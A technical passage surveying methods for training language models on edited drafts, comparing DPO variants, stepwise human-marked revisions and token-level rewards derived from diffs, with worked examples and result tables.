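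APO-zero doesn't remove gradient entanglement. At the start of training, its step points in the same direction as DPO's. The directions differ once the probabilities have moved, because APO-zero weights each response's gradient separately, by $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$. This weight is largest at $r = 0$ and shrinks as the response's probability moves away from its starting value. With the gradients from the earlier example, if $r_c$ has fallen to −0.5 and $r_r$ to −1.5, the weights are 0.235 and 0.149. The chosen log-probability then changes by $0.235 \times 1.0 - 0.149 \times 1.2 \approx +0.06$, whereas a DPO step at the same point would still lower it.

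D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared the losses on the CLAIR pairs, in which GPT-4-turbo revised drafts by Llama 3 8B. The table gives the change in points on the two versions of MixEval-Hard, for the best of 18 checkpoints and for the average of all 18. KTO-pair is a paired version of an existing loss that also raises the probability of the chosen response.

| Loss | First version, best | First version, average | Second version, best | Second version, average |
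|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 |
| KTO-pair | +2.15 | +0.79 | +4.65 | +2.92 |
| DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 |
| APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −1.20 | −3.61 |

APO-zero leads in every column, and APO-down made the model worse, as expected when the revisions are better than the model's own answers. The size of APO-zero's lead over DPO is less certain. For the best checkpoint, it is 7.1 points on the first version but only 0.9 on the second. All the losses also used the same learning rate for 18 passes over the data, which may have hurt DPO in particular. On held-out pairs, DPO behaved like APO-zero early in training and like APO-down afterwards, so stopping sooner might have helped it.

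The other datasets mostly fit the theory. APO-down was the best loss when weaker models had written most of the chosen responses. On pairs of Llama's own answers, APO-zero had the best single checkpoint on both versions, and APO-down had the best average.

DPO has also performed poorly on other edited data. The summaries from Misra and colleagues' model needed more editing after DPO training than before, and DPO collapsed on the stepwise edits that CH-Wang and colleagues collected.

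### Which version the model finds more probable

The margin can improve while the model still gives the draft a higher probability than the revision. This happened with Llama after training on CLAIR pairs, because it was much more likely to write the drafts before training.

Berger and colleagues measured how often a model gives a human-corrected machine translation a higher average log-probability per token than the original. Because the correction is always preferred in these pairs, they trained with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the log-ratios instead of an ever larger one. On their English–German test set, the corrected version had the higher average in 57.80 per cent of pairs before training and 68.27 per cent after it. This is a clear improvement, but the trained model still gave the original a higher probability in almost a third of the pairs. On English–Russian,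 where people had left more than half of the translations unchanged, the gain on test data was too small to be significant.

IPO made both versions less probable on average, the original much more so. SFT on the corrections made both more probable on the German data, although the machine translations were not in the training data. SFT followed by IPO raised the probability of the corrections while keeping that of the originals close to or below its starting level, and gave the highest share, 69.87 per cent.

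### Newer fixes

The simplest fix is to weaken the push against the rejected response. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this by multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio by a number between 0 and 1. With 0.8 and the gradients used above, the chosen response rises by $1.0 - 0.8 \times 1.2 = 0.04$ instead of falling by 0.2, but the margin grows by only 0.44 instead of 0.6. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever the inner product is positive but smaller than the rejected gradient's squared length. They tested the method on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B with ordinary preference datasets, not edits.

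*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) limits how much the loss can fall when the model lowers the probability of the rejected response. It replaces that probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities for the response. With a single pair and an equal mixture, the chosen response's probability can't fall below half its original value as long as every step lowers the loss.

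The usual remedy, adding an SFT term, has also drawn criticism. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an SFT weight of 1, a common setting, the SFT term pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and its share grows as training continues. Much of the benefit of the combined loss may therefore come from imitating the chosen responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

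Other methods work on individual tokens. *ConfPO* (2025) trains only on tokens the model gives a low probability, since these have the largest gradients. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each token of the rejected response a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights where penalizing the token would probably harm the chosen response. With edited pairs, a developer can take the weights from the diff between the two responses.

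Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, test their fix on nearly identical pairs, which they made by damaging correct answers rather than revising drafts. The task is to extract structured records from text, where one wrong label can spoil an otherwise correct record. For 60 per cent of the pairs, they picked errors to match mistakes the model had made on other examples. Their loss adds an SFT-like term only for tokens in the preferred answer that the model is unsure of. On a set of scientific texts, it improved the scores for labels and links by 11.59 per cent relative to SFT, and it beat the strongest DPO variants in every comparison.

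The closest test on edited drafts comes from Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*. They train Chinese-language models to act as therapists for autistic children, and want them to stop agreeing with a child's wrong answers. GPT-4.1 rewrote the model's overly agreeable replies with as few changes as possible, and produced bad versions of its good replies. In the rejected response, their loss gives more weight to the tokens that differ and less to the shared ones.

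A human expert judged the replies of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After SFT, 57 to 65 per cent of replies avoided the fault. DPO raised this to 80–88 per cent, and the weighted loss to 89–93 per cent. ConfPO did worse than DPO, partly because only about 60 per cent of the low-probability tokens matched the faulty ones.

So DPO taught these models the intended lesson, but it also affected the rest of the reply. The probabilities of words shared by both responses drifted, and the models became worse at ending replies at the right point, which coincided with long and repetitive output.

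If the weighting counts shared tokens fully in the chosen response but only half in the rejected one, half of the log-ratio for the words before the first change stays in the loss instead of cancelling. Training then makes the shared opening more probable, much as a small SFT term would. Some of the improvement may come from this rather than from the focus on the changed words. The replies were also only about 15 characters long, and the training pairs had an average similarity of 37 per cent, so the results are weak evidence about one-word corrections in long answers.

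## Marking passages for revision instead of choosing between two answers

CH-Wang and colleagues base their method on the fact that pointing to the bad parts of a long answer is much quicker than rewriting them. People mark the passages they dislike and say why, and the model that wrote the answer revises it. The researchers compared training on these revisions with training on ordinary preference pairs, where people choose between two answers.

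Choosing between two long answers is hard because each is usually better in some respects. Berger and colleagues point out that in machine translation, choices between two outputs have proved less reliable than ratings on a five-point scale. They argue that a correction should be more reliable because the editor knows it should be better than the original. The argument is weaker when a model writes the revision, since the model may misunderstand the complaint or fail to fix the problem.

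### From marked passages to training pairs

GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. One was a request for a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct then wrote two answers to each question, with the source document in its prompt.

In a pilot study, three annotators marked 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as wordiness or misrepresenting the source. Four new annotators then marked passages in both answers in each pair, ticked the reasons that applied, and picked the better answer. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer and very few liked ones.

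The researchers gave the same Llama model the marked answer, the reasons, the question and the source document. They told it to fix one disliked passage at a time, from the beginning of the answer to the end, and to print the whole answer after each fix. It could change the surrounding words to keep the text coherent, but was supposed to keep the length about the same unless the feedback called for a change. The researchers used edit distance to detect sequences that broke the one-edit rule, and regenerated them.

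The result is a chain of versions from the draft $a^0$ to the final revision $a^*$:

$$a^0 \rightarrow a^1 \rightarrow a^2 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow a^*$$

Each arrow gives one edited pair, with the later version as the chosen response. The 277 annotated answers produced 1,303 such steps.

One answer discusses what a disappointed reviewer had expected from a nacho restaurant. The final revision drops a sentence from the introduction and leaves the points about customisation and value for money unchanged. It expands the point about toppings to say that each chip should be well covered and that a poor ratio of toppings to chips makes the dish feel incomplete. Some readers would find this more helpful, and others would find it padded.

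### Time and agreement

Annotators took an average of 455 seconds to mark two answers and choose between them, compared with 419 seconds just to choose. Marking added only 9 per cent to the time, probably because most of the work in both tasks is reading a difficult question and two long answers. It produced about 9.4 edited pairs in addition to the choice, so each pair took roughly 44 seconds instead of 419. However, CH-Wang and colleagues warn that the different kinds of pair may not be equally useful for training.

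Earlier studies also suggest that marking takes little time. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), workers took about six minutes to mark and correct the errors in one answer, and about the same time to compare four answers. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) asked ten people, mostly translation students, to mark errors in some machine translations and correct others. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it.

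CH-Wang and colleagues had all four annotators work on the same 100 items to measure agreement. Their choices between answers had a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, which the researchers call moderate (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement on the exact passages marked and the reasons for marking them was negligible.

CH-Wang and colleagues treat the variation in what annotators marked as information about the range of human preferences rather than as a sign of bad data. Nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, so a person who left a passage unmarked might still have accepted someone else's complaint about it. Their interpretation is plausible, but they didn't test it by showing annotators each other's marks.

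The older studies support this reading only in part. When two workers marked errors in the same 300 answers for *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, they rarely agreed on exact boundaries but agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained factual errors. Much of the disagreement can therefore come from where a mark starts and ends. Kreutzer and colleagues removed this problem by comparing only the share of words each person marked in a sentence. Agreement was still only 0.20 for marks, compared with 0.54 for corrections, on a scale where 0 again means chance. Their annotators seem to have had different standards for how much was wrong, so a chain based on one person's marks may fix things another person would have left alone.

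### Human ratings of the trained models

CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on several kinds of preference pair. "First edits" pair the draft with the version that fixes only its first disliked passage, "full rewrites" pair the draft with the final revision, and "stepwise edits" pair each version in the chain with the next. Stepwise edits give almost five times as many pairs, so the researchers also trained a model on a sample of 277 of them to match the number used for the other methods.

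Four people compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted their 263 judgments into Elo scores, a rating system known from chess. If two models have scores $R_i$ and $R_j$, the expected probability that the first one wins is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

with a draw counted as half a win. This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. The table shows the human Elo scores, the win rate they imply for the stepwise model against each of the others, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for each model's difference from the stepwise model. The last column has Elo scores from a GPT-4 judge, based on 138 prompts.

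| Training | Human Elo | Expected wins for stepwise | Difference from stepwise, 95% interval | GPT-4 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1383 | 81% | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| SFT on final revisions | 1377 | 81% | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Choice pairs | 1465 | 73% | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edits | 1525 | 65% | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 1612 | 53% | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, sample of 277 | 1620 | 52% | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
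| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 | 1634 | – | – | 1629 |

In the human ratings, the stepwise model scored 169 points higher than the model trained on choice pairs, so people should prefer its answer about 73 per cent of the time. But the interval runs from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to win rates from just over 50 to 81 per cent. The ratings therefore show that the stepwise model was better, but leave the size of its advantage very uncertain. The GPT-4 judge gave a gap of 253 points, with an interval from 207 to 291.

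The researchers calculated the intervals by drawing 40 prompts at random from the original 40, with repeats allowed, and refitting the scores. They did this 1,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the differences. Seven models make 21 possible pairs, so the 263 human judgments come to only about 12 or 13 per pair.

The stepwise model's 22-point lead over full rewrites could easily be due to chance, because its interval includes zero. The same is true of its 109-point lead over first edits in the human ratings, though the difference was clear with GPT-4 as the judge. The published intervals are all for comparisons with the stepwise model, so they don't show whether first edits or full rewrites were significantly better than choice pairs.

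### Why the comparison with choice pairs isn't exact

CH-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models for edited pairs on the final revisions before training them on the pairs. The model for choice pairs started from the base model, because a developer who collects only choices would have no revisions to imitate. Fine-tuning alone made little difference to the ratings (1377 against 1383), so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it might have prepared the models to learn more from the pairs.

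The losses also differed. The researchers tried four for each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on validation data. DPO did best for choice pairs, and APO-down, which makes both responses less probable, did best for all the edited pairs. Choosing the best loss for each method is a fair way to compare complete recipes, but isolating the effect of the data would also require training on choice pairs from the fine-tuned model with the same loss.

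The number of pairs seems to matter little, since the sample of 277 steps did almost as well as all 1,303. Which steps are included may matter more. The 277 first edits each fix the earliest disliked passage in an answer, while the sampled steps include corrections from throughout the answers, and the GPT-4 judge rated the sampled steps 167 points higher. CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that marking just one passage per answer might work well, which would reduce the annotators' work, but they haven't tried this with annotators.

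### Are the middle versions improvements?

CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that the middle versions, which are only partly revised, may be worse than the draft. For example, an answer that is too formal in three places has a mixed tone after the first fix. The researchers didn't have people or models compare the versions, so they don't know how many steps are mislabelled.

The structure of the chain offers some protection. Every middle version is the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in the next. At the start of DPO training, all pairs have equal weight, so when the pushes from a chain of $n$ steps are added up, the middle versions cancel:

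$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \big[\nabla g_\theta(a^{i+1}) - \nabla g_\theta(a^i)\big] = \nabla g_\theta(a^*) - \nabla g_\theta(a^0)$$

Here $\nabla g_\theta$ is the gradient of a version's log-ratio, and $a^n$ is the final revision $a^*$. The right side is the push from a single full-rewrite pair. One pair would wrongly favour a bad middle version, and the next would penalise it. The cancellation becomes inexact once training gives the pairs different weights, and it doesn't hold for APO-down even at the start. Randomly sampling steps also breaks up the chains, yet the model trained on such a sample scored 1620, so mislabelled steps can't have done much damage.

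In practice, DPO training could still collapse on stepwise edits, possibly because of likelihood displacement. CH-Wang and colleagues consider it an open question how to train on revisions in a principled way. They tested only an 8-billion-parameter model, so it isn't known whether the method would improve far stronger models.

### Other comparisons of improvements and choices

Tucker and colleagues used DPO for both kinds of feedback, which makes their comparison cleaner in one respect. Their 13-billion-parameter assistant had a win rate of 59 per cent over the original model when trained on simulated users' improvements, compared with 54 per cent when trained on choices. This advantage is smaller than the one for summaries.

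They also varied the size of the improvements in an experiment with a 124-million-parameter model that wrote film reviews. The model learned faster from larger improvements, and even the smallest ones worked about as well as choosing between two answers. The gains in these experiments could come from a stronger model's writing, but those in CH-Wang and colleagues' study can't, because there the model revised its own answers.

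The evidence from marked errors without model rewrites is less decisive. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* compares a question-answering model trained on marked errors with one trained on the same workers' choices between answers. People preferred the first model's answer in 61 of 200 test cases (30.5 per cent) and the second's in 49 (24.5 per cent), and rated the rest as ties. The difference could well be chance, although the first model made fewer errors of each kind.

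Kreutzer and colleagues compared training a translation model on marks with training it on full corrections. About 1,000 sentences of either kind raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 23.9 to 24.6. A fifth of the corrections, which took about as much effort as all the marks, gave a score of 24.1, not significantly better than before training.

*RLHF-V* (2023) describes a model that answers questions about images and was trained on people's corrections to its descriptions. With about 1,400 prompts, it outperformed contemporary models trained on roughly ten times as much preference data. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison shows that a small set of corrections can be enough but doesn't measure how many choices between two answers one correction is worth.

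In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) took feedback from ordinary chats. In about a quarter of the user messages they studied, the user asked again with a correction or clarification. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct revised its responses using these messages, and the researchers trained it with DPO on the pairs of original and revised responses. For comparison, they had the model write 64 responses to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst.

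In a study with ten participants, the two methods did about equally well, winning 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model. But on AlpacaEval, the model trained on revisions scored 35.2 and the other model scored 77.9. Jin and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval's single requests are unlike the longer chats the revisions came from. The reward model also scored new responses throughout training, while the revisions were fixed in advance, so we can't tell from the gap which kind of pair is more informative.

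### How much the human marks contribute

CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the model would improve its answers by revising them without any marks. Other studies suggest that it would. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), people preferred a model's revised summary to its first attempt 59.4 per cent of the time when the model revised without feedback, and 63.9 per cent of the time when it used feedback written by people.

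Jin and colleagues trained a model using a similar control, in which the model wrote the chosen responses from scratch, without seeing the user's complaint or its own earlier response. On their main test, in which a model judged how satisfied each user would be, training on these responses raised the score from 32.5 to 46.3. Training on revisions based on the user's feedback raised it to 52.0, so about 70 per cent of the gain didn't require the feedback. On AlpacaEval, the scores were almost the same, at 35.2 with feedback and 34.7 without.

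Filtering mattered more. Jin and colleagues discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality data. Without these filters, the gain on the tests based on real users fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. CH-Wang and colleagues checked only the form of their edits, so a similar filter might improve their chains.

However, a model judge may not detect what feedback adds. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without user feedback. The revisions made without feedback fixed the user's complaint less often, yet the judge preferred them in most settings. The filters and the GPT-4 scores in the table may have the same problem, although the human ratings there support the same conclusion as the GPT-4 scores.

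Having the original model write the revision avoids one problem with human editing. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 clinical notes drafted by a model and edited by clinicians. They estimate that over 45 per cent of the edited notes contain at least one change based on information the model didn't have, perhaps something the clinician saw but nobody recorded. A model that imitates such edits may learn to make up similar details. In CH-Wang and colleagues' method, the reviser works from the same document as the original answer, so an annotator's outside knowledge can reach the revision only through a written comment.

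## Rewards for single words and passages, taken from the diff

CH-Wang and colleagues asked people to mark the passages they disliked. A developer who already has drafts and their revisions can get similar marks from a diff, without asking anyone. Words the editor removed count as bad, and words the editor added count as good. Training can then reward or penalise each word instead of giving the whole response a single score.

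### From a diff to labels

The developer aligns the draft with the revision using the shortest list of edits, as in the Levenshtein distance. Each deleted or replaced word in the draft gets a negative label, and each new word in the revision gets a positive one. In the crust example, "iron" is negative and "aluminium" is positive.

The shortest list of edits can differ from the edits the editor made. Suppose a response wrongly ends with "iron", and the revision ends "silicon, and aluminium, with iron in fourth place". Replacing "iron" and adding the rest takes six edits, but inserting words on either side of it takes only five, so the shortest list counts the mistaken "iron" as unchanged. *GAW-PO* describes a worse version of this problem in a method that ignores context and treats a rejected word as shared if it appears anywhere in the chosen response.

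The diff gives unchanged words no label. The editor may have approved of them, overlooked them, or stopped before reaching them. Every method therefore needs a rule for these words, which usually make up most of the text.

### Edited clinical notes

Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, worked with notes that a model had drafted from conversations between doctors and patients. Doctors and scribes corrected the notes as part of their normal work, and changed only about 6 per cent of the words. The researchers' method, SALT, uses two losses for single words. If the model gives a word the probability $p$, the losses are

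$$L_{\text{raise}} = -\log p \qquad\qquad L_{\text{lower}} = -\log(1-p)$$

SALT uses $L_{\text{lower}}$ for words the editor deleted or replaced, and $L_{\text{raise}}$ for words the editor kept or added. (The printed formula uses $L_{\text{lower}}$ for added words too, which contradicts the paper's own description. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), which applies SALT to synthetic edits of clinical summaries, describes raising them.)

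The ordinary SFT loss has no term for "iron". With SALT, lowering the word's probability from 0.6 to 0.1 reduces its loss from 0.92 to 0.11. SALT's incentive to lower the probability weakens as it approaches zero, whereas DPO's loss can keep falling as an already improbable word becomes even less likely.

Yao and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. SALT scored 0.394 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the edited notes, compared with 0.381 for SFT on the revisions and 0.379 for the better of two DPO runs. They explain that DPO penalises the whole draft, although most of its words also appear in the revision. The differences are small, the model was very small even for 2023, and they tried only two DPO settings.

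In a second measurement, on a different model, SALT produced 5 per cent fewer of the words that editors had deleted than SFT on the revisions did, but as a side effect it also produced 7 per cent fewer of the words they had added. Among medical terms alone, however, it produced 7 per cent more of the added words.

### A reward model that scores every word

Xu and colleagues train a reward model that gives each word a reward $r_t$, and define the reward of a response as the average over its words. They put this average into the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For a draft of $T$ words and a revision of $T'$ words, the loss depends on the difference

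$$R(y') - R(y) = \left(\frac{1}{T'} - \frac{1}{T}\right)\sum_{\text{kept}} r_t \;+\; \frac{1}{T'}\sum_{\text{added}} r_t \;-\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{removed}} r_t$$

This assumes that a kept word has the same reward in both texts. If the lengths match, the first term is zero and the unchanged words drop out.

In the crust example, the two answers' average rewards differ by a tenth of the gap between the rewards for "aluminium" and "iron". Rewards of 1 and −1 give a difference of 0.2, so the predicted probability of preferring the revision is only 0.55. A probability of 0.95 would require a gap of about 30, or about 300 in an answer of 100 words. Averaging therefore makes it hard for a small correction in a long answer to change the predicted probability much.

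The original and revised responses often differ in length too. In one printed example, about how machine learning algorithms work, the edit expanded the answer from 89 words to 138. Each kept word's reward then enters the difference with a weight of about −0.004. If 80 kept words each had a reward of 1, they would count 0.32 against the revision, and training could reduce the loss by lowering the rewards of these words, even though the edit didn't change them.

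In the experiments, Claude 2 minimally edited the less preferred response in each pair of an existing dataset. The edited version replaced the response people had originally preferred, so the amount of data stayed the same. LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, was then trained with reinforcement learning. Its win rate against a fixed reference model was 46.5 per cent with the original pairs, 51.2 per cent with edited pairs and a reward for the whole response, and 51.6 per cent with edited pairs and word rewards. Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points, so the 0.4-point gain from word rewards could easily be chance. Word rewards also shortened the reinforcement learning from four hours to two.

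The 4.7 points from the edited data are larger, but Claude was also the judge and may have favoured answers that resembled its own edits. Xu and colleagues took the 46.5 figure from an earlier paper, so it may have come from a different judge.

They also report that the reward model ranked the better response higher 85.2 per cent of the time after training on edited data, compared with 58.2 per cent after training on the original data. They describe the test only as "the evaluation set". If it contains pairs edited by Claude, the model trained on edited data was trained on the same kind of pair, and may just have learned to recognise Claude's additions. A 27-point gain on pairs ranked by people would be much stronger evidence.

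### Graded word rewards

*TLCR* (2024) trains on the labels from the diff directly. GPT-4 minimally revises the rejected response, with the chosen response in view so that it can work out why people preferred it. A second model, the discriminator $D$, learns to predict each word's label from the text before it. The target is 1 for added words, 0 for removed words and 0.5 for unchanged ones. During reinforcement learning, each word $y_t$ that the language model writes gets the reward

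$$r_t = 2\,D(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - 1$$

If editors remove "iron" in 80 per cent of similar contexts and keep it in the rest, the best prediction for $D$ is 0.1 and the reward is −0.8. In general, the ideal reward is the share of cases in which editors add a word minus the share in which they remove it. It measures how consistently editors change a word, not how serious the mistake is. A comma that every editor deletes would get −1, while a dangerous claim that half of them miss would get −0.5.

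The table shows scores for Llama 2 7B on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, and the fixed word rewards are −1, 0 and 1.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 3.90 |
| DPO | 4.33 |
| RL, original pairs, reward for the whole response | 4.68 |
| RL, edited pairs, reward for the whole response | 4.21 |
| RL, edited pairs, fixed word rewards | 4.89 |
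| RL, edited pairs, graded word rewards | 5.04 |

These results almost reverse those of Xu and colleagues. Edited pairs did worse than the original pairs when the reward covered the whole response, and word rewards then added 0.83. One possible reason is that the discriminator learned from a label for every word, while Xu and colleagues' reward model inferred word rewards from one preference per pair. The studies also used different prompts, editors and judges. Five people chose among four answers to each of 100 prompts, and 45 per cent of the time they picked the answer from the model trained with graded rewards, so GPT-4's assessment of training data it had helped to write isn't the only evidence for the result.

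### Rewards from a model that rewrites

A model trained to correct answers can provide word rewards without a discriminator. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, call their version RLMEC. Claude 2 finds the first wrong step in a solution and rewrites the solution from there with as few changes as possible. A smaller model learns to do the same. For each word in a new solution, this rewriter then gives the probability $P$ that it would write that word itself, and the reward is

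$$r_t = \text{clip}\,(P - 0.5)$$

Clipping keeps the reward between 0 and 0.5 for correct solutions and between −0.1 and 0 for wrong ones, so only doubtful words matter in wrong solutions.

If the rewriter gives "iron" a probability of 0.02, the reward is −0.48, clipped to −0.1. Even if "silicon" has a probability of 0.95, it gets zero because the answer as a whole is wrong. The threshold of 0.5 can penalize correct words when several would be equally good. If the rewriter divides its probability evenly among three correct words, each has 0.33 and, after clipping, gets the same penalty as "iron".

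With a model of 13 billion parameters, RLMEC reached an average accuracy of 68.6 per cent on question answering and 44.3 per cent on mathematics, compared with 64.6 and 40.9 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. The word rewards explain little of this improvement. When Chen and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 0.7 points on three tests and rose by 0.2 on the fourth. RLMEC also trains the model to imitate the rewritten solutions, and this imitation without reinforcement learning came within 1.7 points of the full method on all four tests. Without the imitation, accuracy on the mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 58.2 to 7.4 per cent.

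*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2024) trains a rewriter on ordinary preference pairs, without collecting any edits. The rewriter learns to turn the rejected response into the chosen one and to copy a chosen response unchanged. It then rewrites each new response from the language model, and every word of the response gets a reward of 1 until the first difference from the rewrite. After that, words that match the rewrite get 0 and words that differ get −1.

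GPT-4 preferred models trained this way to those trained with an ordinary reward model in 68 to 88 per cent of comparisons, across three tasks and two models (2 and 7 billion parameters). But Zhou and colleagues also tried adding up the word rewards and giving the total to the whole response, and models trained that way won 67 to 79 per cent of comparisons. On both summarising tasks, assigning the rewards to individual words changed the win rate by less than two percentage points, so most of the benefit there seems to come from a better reward model.

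Summing rewards over words also creates an incentive for the model to change the length of its answers. In *TLCR*, models trained with only the positive rewards wrote longer responses, which earned more reward, and models trained with only the negative rewards wrote shorter ones. When Zhou and colleagues used only negative rewards, their smaller model wrote nothing 68.5 per cent of the time, and the larger one 86 per cent.

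### Extra weight in a DPO-style loss

Developers can also use the diff without reinforcement learning. The researchers behind *RLHF-V* used people's corrections of invented details in answers about images, with an average of 2.65 corrected passages in 64 words. In the training loss, they replaced the log-probability of a response with the weighted average

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{kept}} \log p_t + \gamma \sum_{\text{changed}} \log p_t\right]$$

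where $p_t$ is the probability of a word and $N$ is the number of kept words plus $\gamma$ times the number of changed words. They set $\gamma$ to 5, so each changed word counts five times as much as an unchanged one.

In the short crust example, $N$ is 14 for both sentences. The nine shared words cancel, which leaves $5/14$ of the usual difference between "aluminium" and "iron". Plain DPO with a smaller $\beta$ would have exactly the same effect. The weighting has a different effect only when shared words follow the correction or when the two texts have different lengths. If the lengths differ, $N$ usually differs too, and then the shared opening no longer cancels.

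Before this training, 74.7 per cent of the model's answers to 146 test prompts contained invented details. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions about images reduced this to 65.1 per cent. The full recipe reduced it to 57.5 per cent with plain DPO on the corrections and 55.5 per cent with the weighted loss, a difference of about three answers. The weighting reduced mistakes about positions, but plain DPO did better on numbers. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026), a later paper on image models, also argues for finer rewards because invented details are often a small part of an otherwise faithful answer.

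Giving every changed word the same extra weight may be a mistake. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced BMC, found that the model usually gave the first word of a wrong passage a low probability and the following words much higher ones. If a model wrongly names Elon Musk as the head of a company, "Musk" is almost certain once it has written "Elon", so a heavy penalty on "Musk" would weaken the correct association between the two names.

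BMC therefore gives each changed word the weight

$$1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{p_t},\, \delta\right)$$

where $\delta$ is a limit that prevents extreme weights. If "Elon" has a probability of 0.1 and "Musk" 0.99, their weights are 11 and about 2, provided the limit is high enough. *ConfPO* gives some support for concentrating on improbable words, since training only on the high-probability ones brought no improvement.

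### Where the diff puts the blame in the wrong place

Omissions are the hardest case because the draft contains no word to penalise. Yao and colleagues give an example in which one patient answers yes to a question about chest pain and another answers no. The model's note for both is "chest pain". The editors changed the notes to "Confirms chest pain" and "Denies chest pain", a difference that could affect treatment. The diff leaves both words of the draft unchanged, so SALT makes the model more likely to begin the second patient's note with "chest", while the revision trains it to begin the same note with "Denies". *TLCR* would avoid this conflict by labelling the draft's words neutral, but then the incomplete note would get no penalty.

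A mistake can also force the editor to change later text that is correct. In the longer original of the crust example, the editor had to replace the sentence about iron's role, so the diff labels its words "magnetic field" negative although the statement is true. Chen and colleagues' rewriter can avoid this problem because it predicts each word from the draft's own earlier words. After "Iron is vital for", it may still give a high probability to a sensible continuation.

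A diff shows moved text as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. If an editor moves a good paragraph from the end of an answer to the beginning, every word in it gets a negative label in the draft and a positive one in the revision. A reward model that reads the preceding text could learn that the position was the problem, but it would need many examples of such moves.

Many faults have more than one good repair. An editor could make the crust sentence true by writing "Three of the most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon, and iron", although this would no longer fully answer the question. The diff would then mark the beginning of the sentence as the fault and leave "iron" unmarked. The labels therefore depend on where the editor chose to make the repair.

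In an example from *TLCR*, the discriminator gave "samoosa" a negative score in a description of the snack. The paper attributes the score to a spelling error, but "samoosa" is a standard spelling in South Africa. The discriminator had probably learned to penalize spellings other than the editor's usual one.

*H²SD* (2026) isolates the effect of wording in a related method. A teacher model scores every word of a correct answer twice, once with and once without an instruction to rephrase the answer. The scores change even though the answer has no mistakes. Part of a word's score can therefore reflect a preference for different wording.

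### Words or passages

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, argue that single words are too small a unit because their rewards are noisy. Suppose a response has $K$ passages, and each word $t$ in passage $k$ has a true reward $r_t$ but receives the passage's reward $r_k$. If $c^2$ is the variance of the noise in one reward, their formula for the total error is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t \in k}(r_t - r_k)^2 + c^2 K$$

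Longer passages increase the first term because good and bad words then share one reward, while shorter passages increase the second term because there are more noisy rewards.

If the true reward in the crust sentence is −1 for "iron" and 0 for the other nine words, and $c^2$ is 0.2, then one reward for the whole sentence gives an error of 1.1. One reward per word gives 2.0, and two rewards, one for "iron" and one for the other nine words, give 0.4. The best division separates the mistake from the rest of the sentence, and a diff can often show where the mistake starts and ends.

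Li and colleagues begin a new passage wherever a reward model's word scores change sharply, rather than using edits. They train only on passages whose reward has the same sign as the whole response's. With models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this raised the win rate by about 10 points and results on standard benchmarks by an average of 1.3 points. In the formula, the noise in a reward doesn't depend on the length of the passage, which may not be true of a real reward model.

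### Comparing predictions instead of texts

Some later methods get rewards for single words without a diff. *Text2Grad* (2025) connects parts of a written critique to the words they concern. Lai and colleagues mention T-REG, a 2025 method in which a model rewrites its own answers in contrasting ways and infers word rewards from the rewrites.

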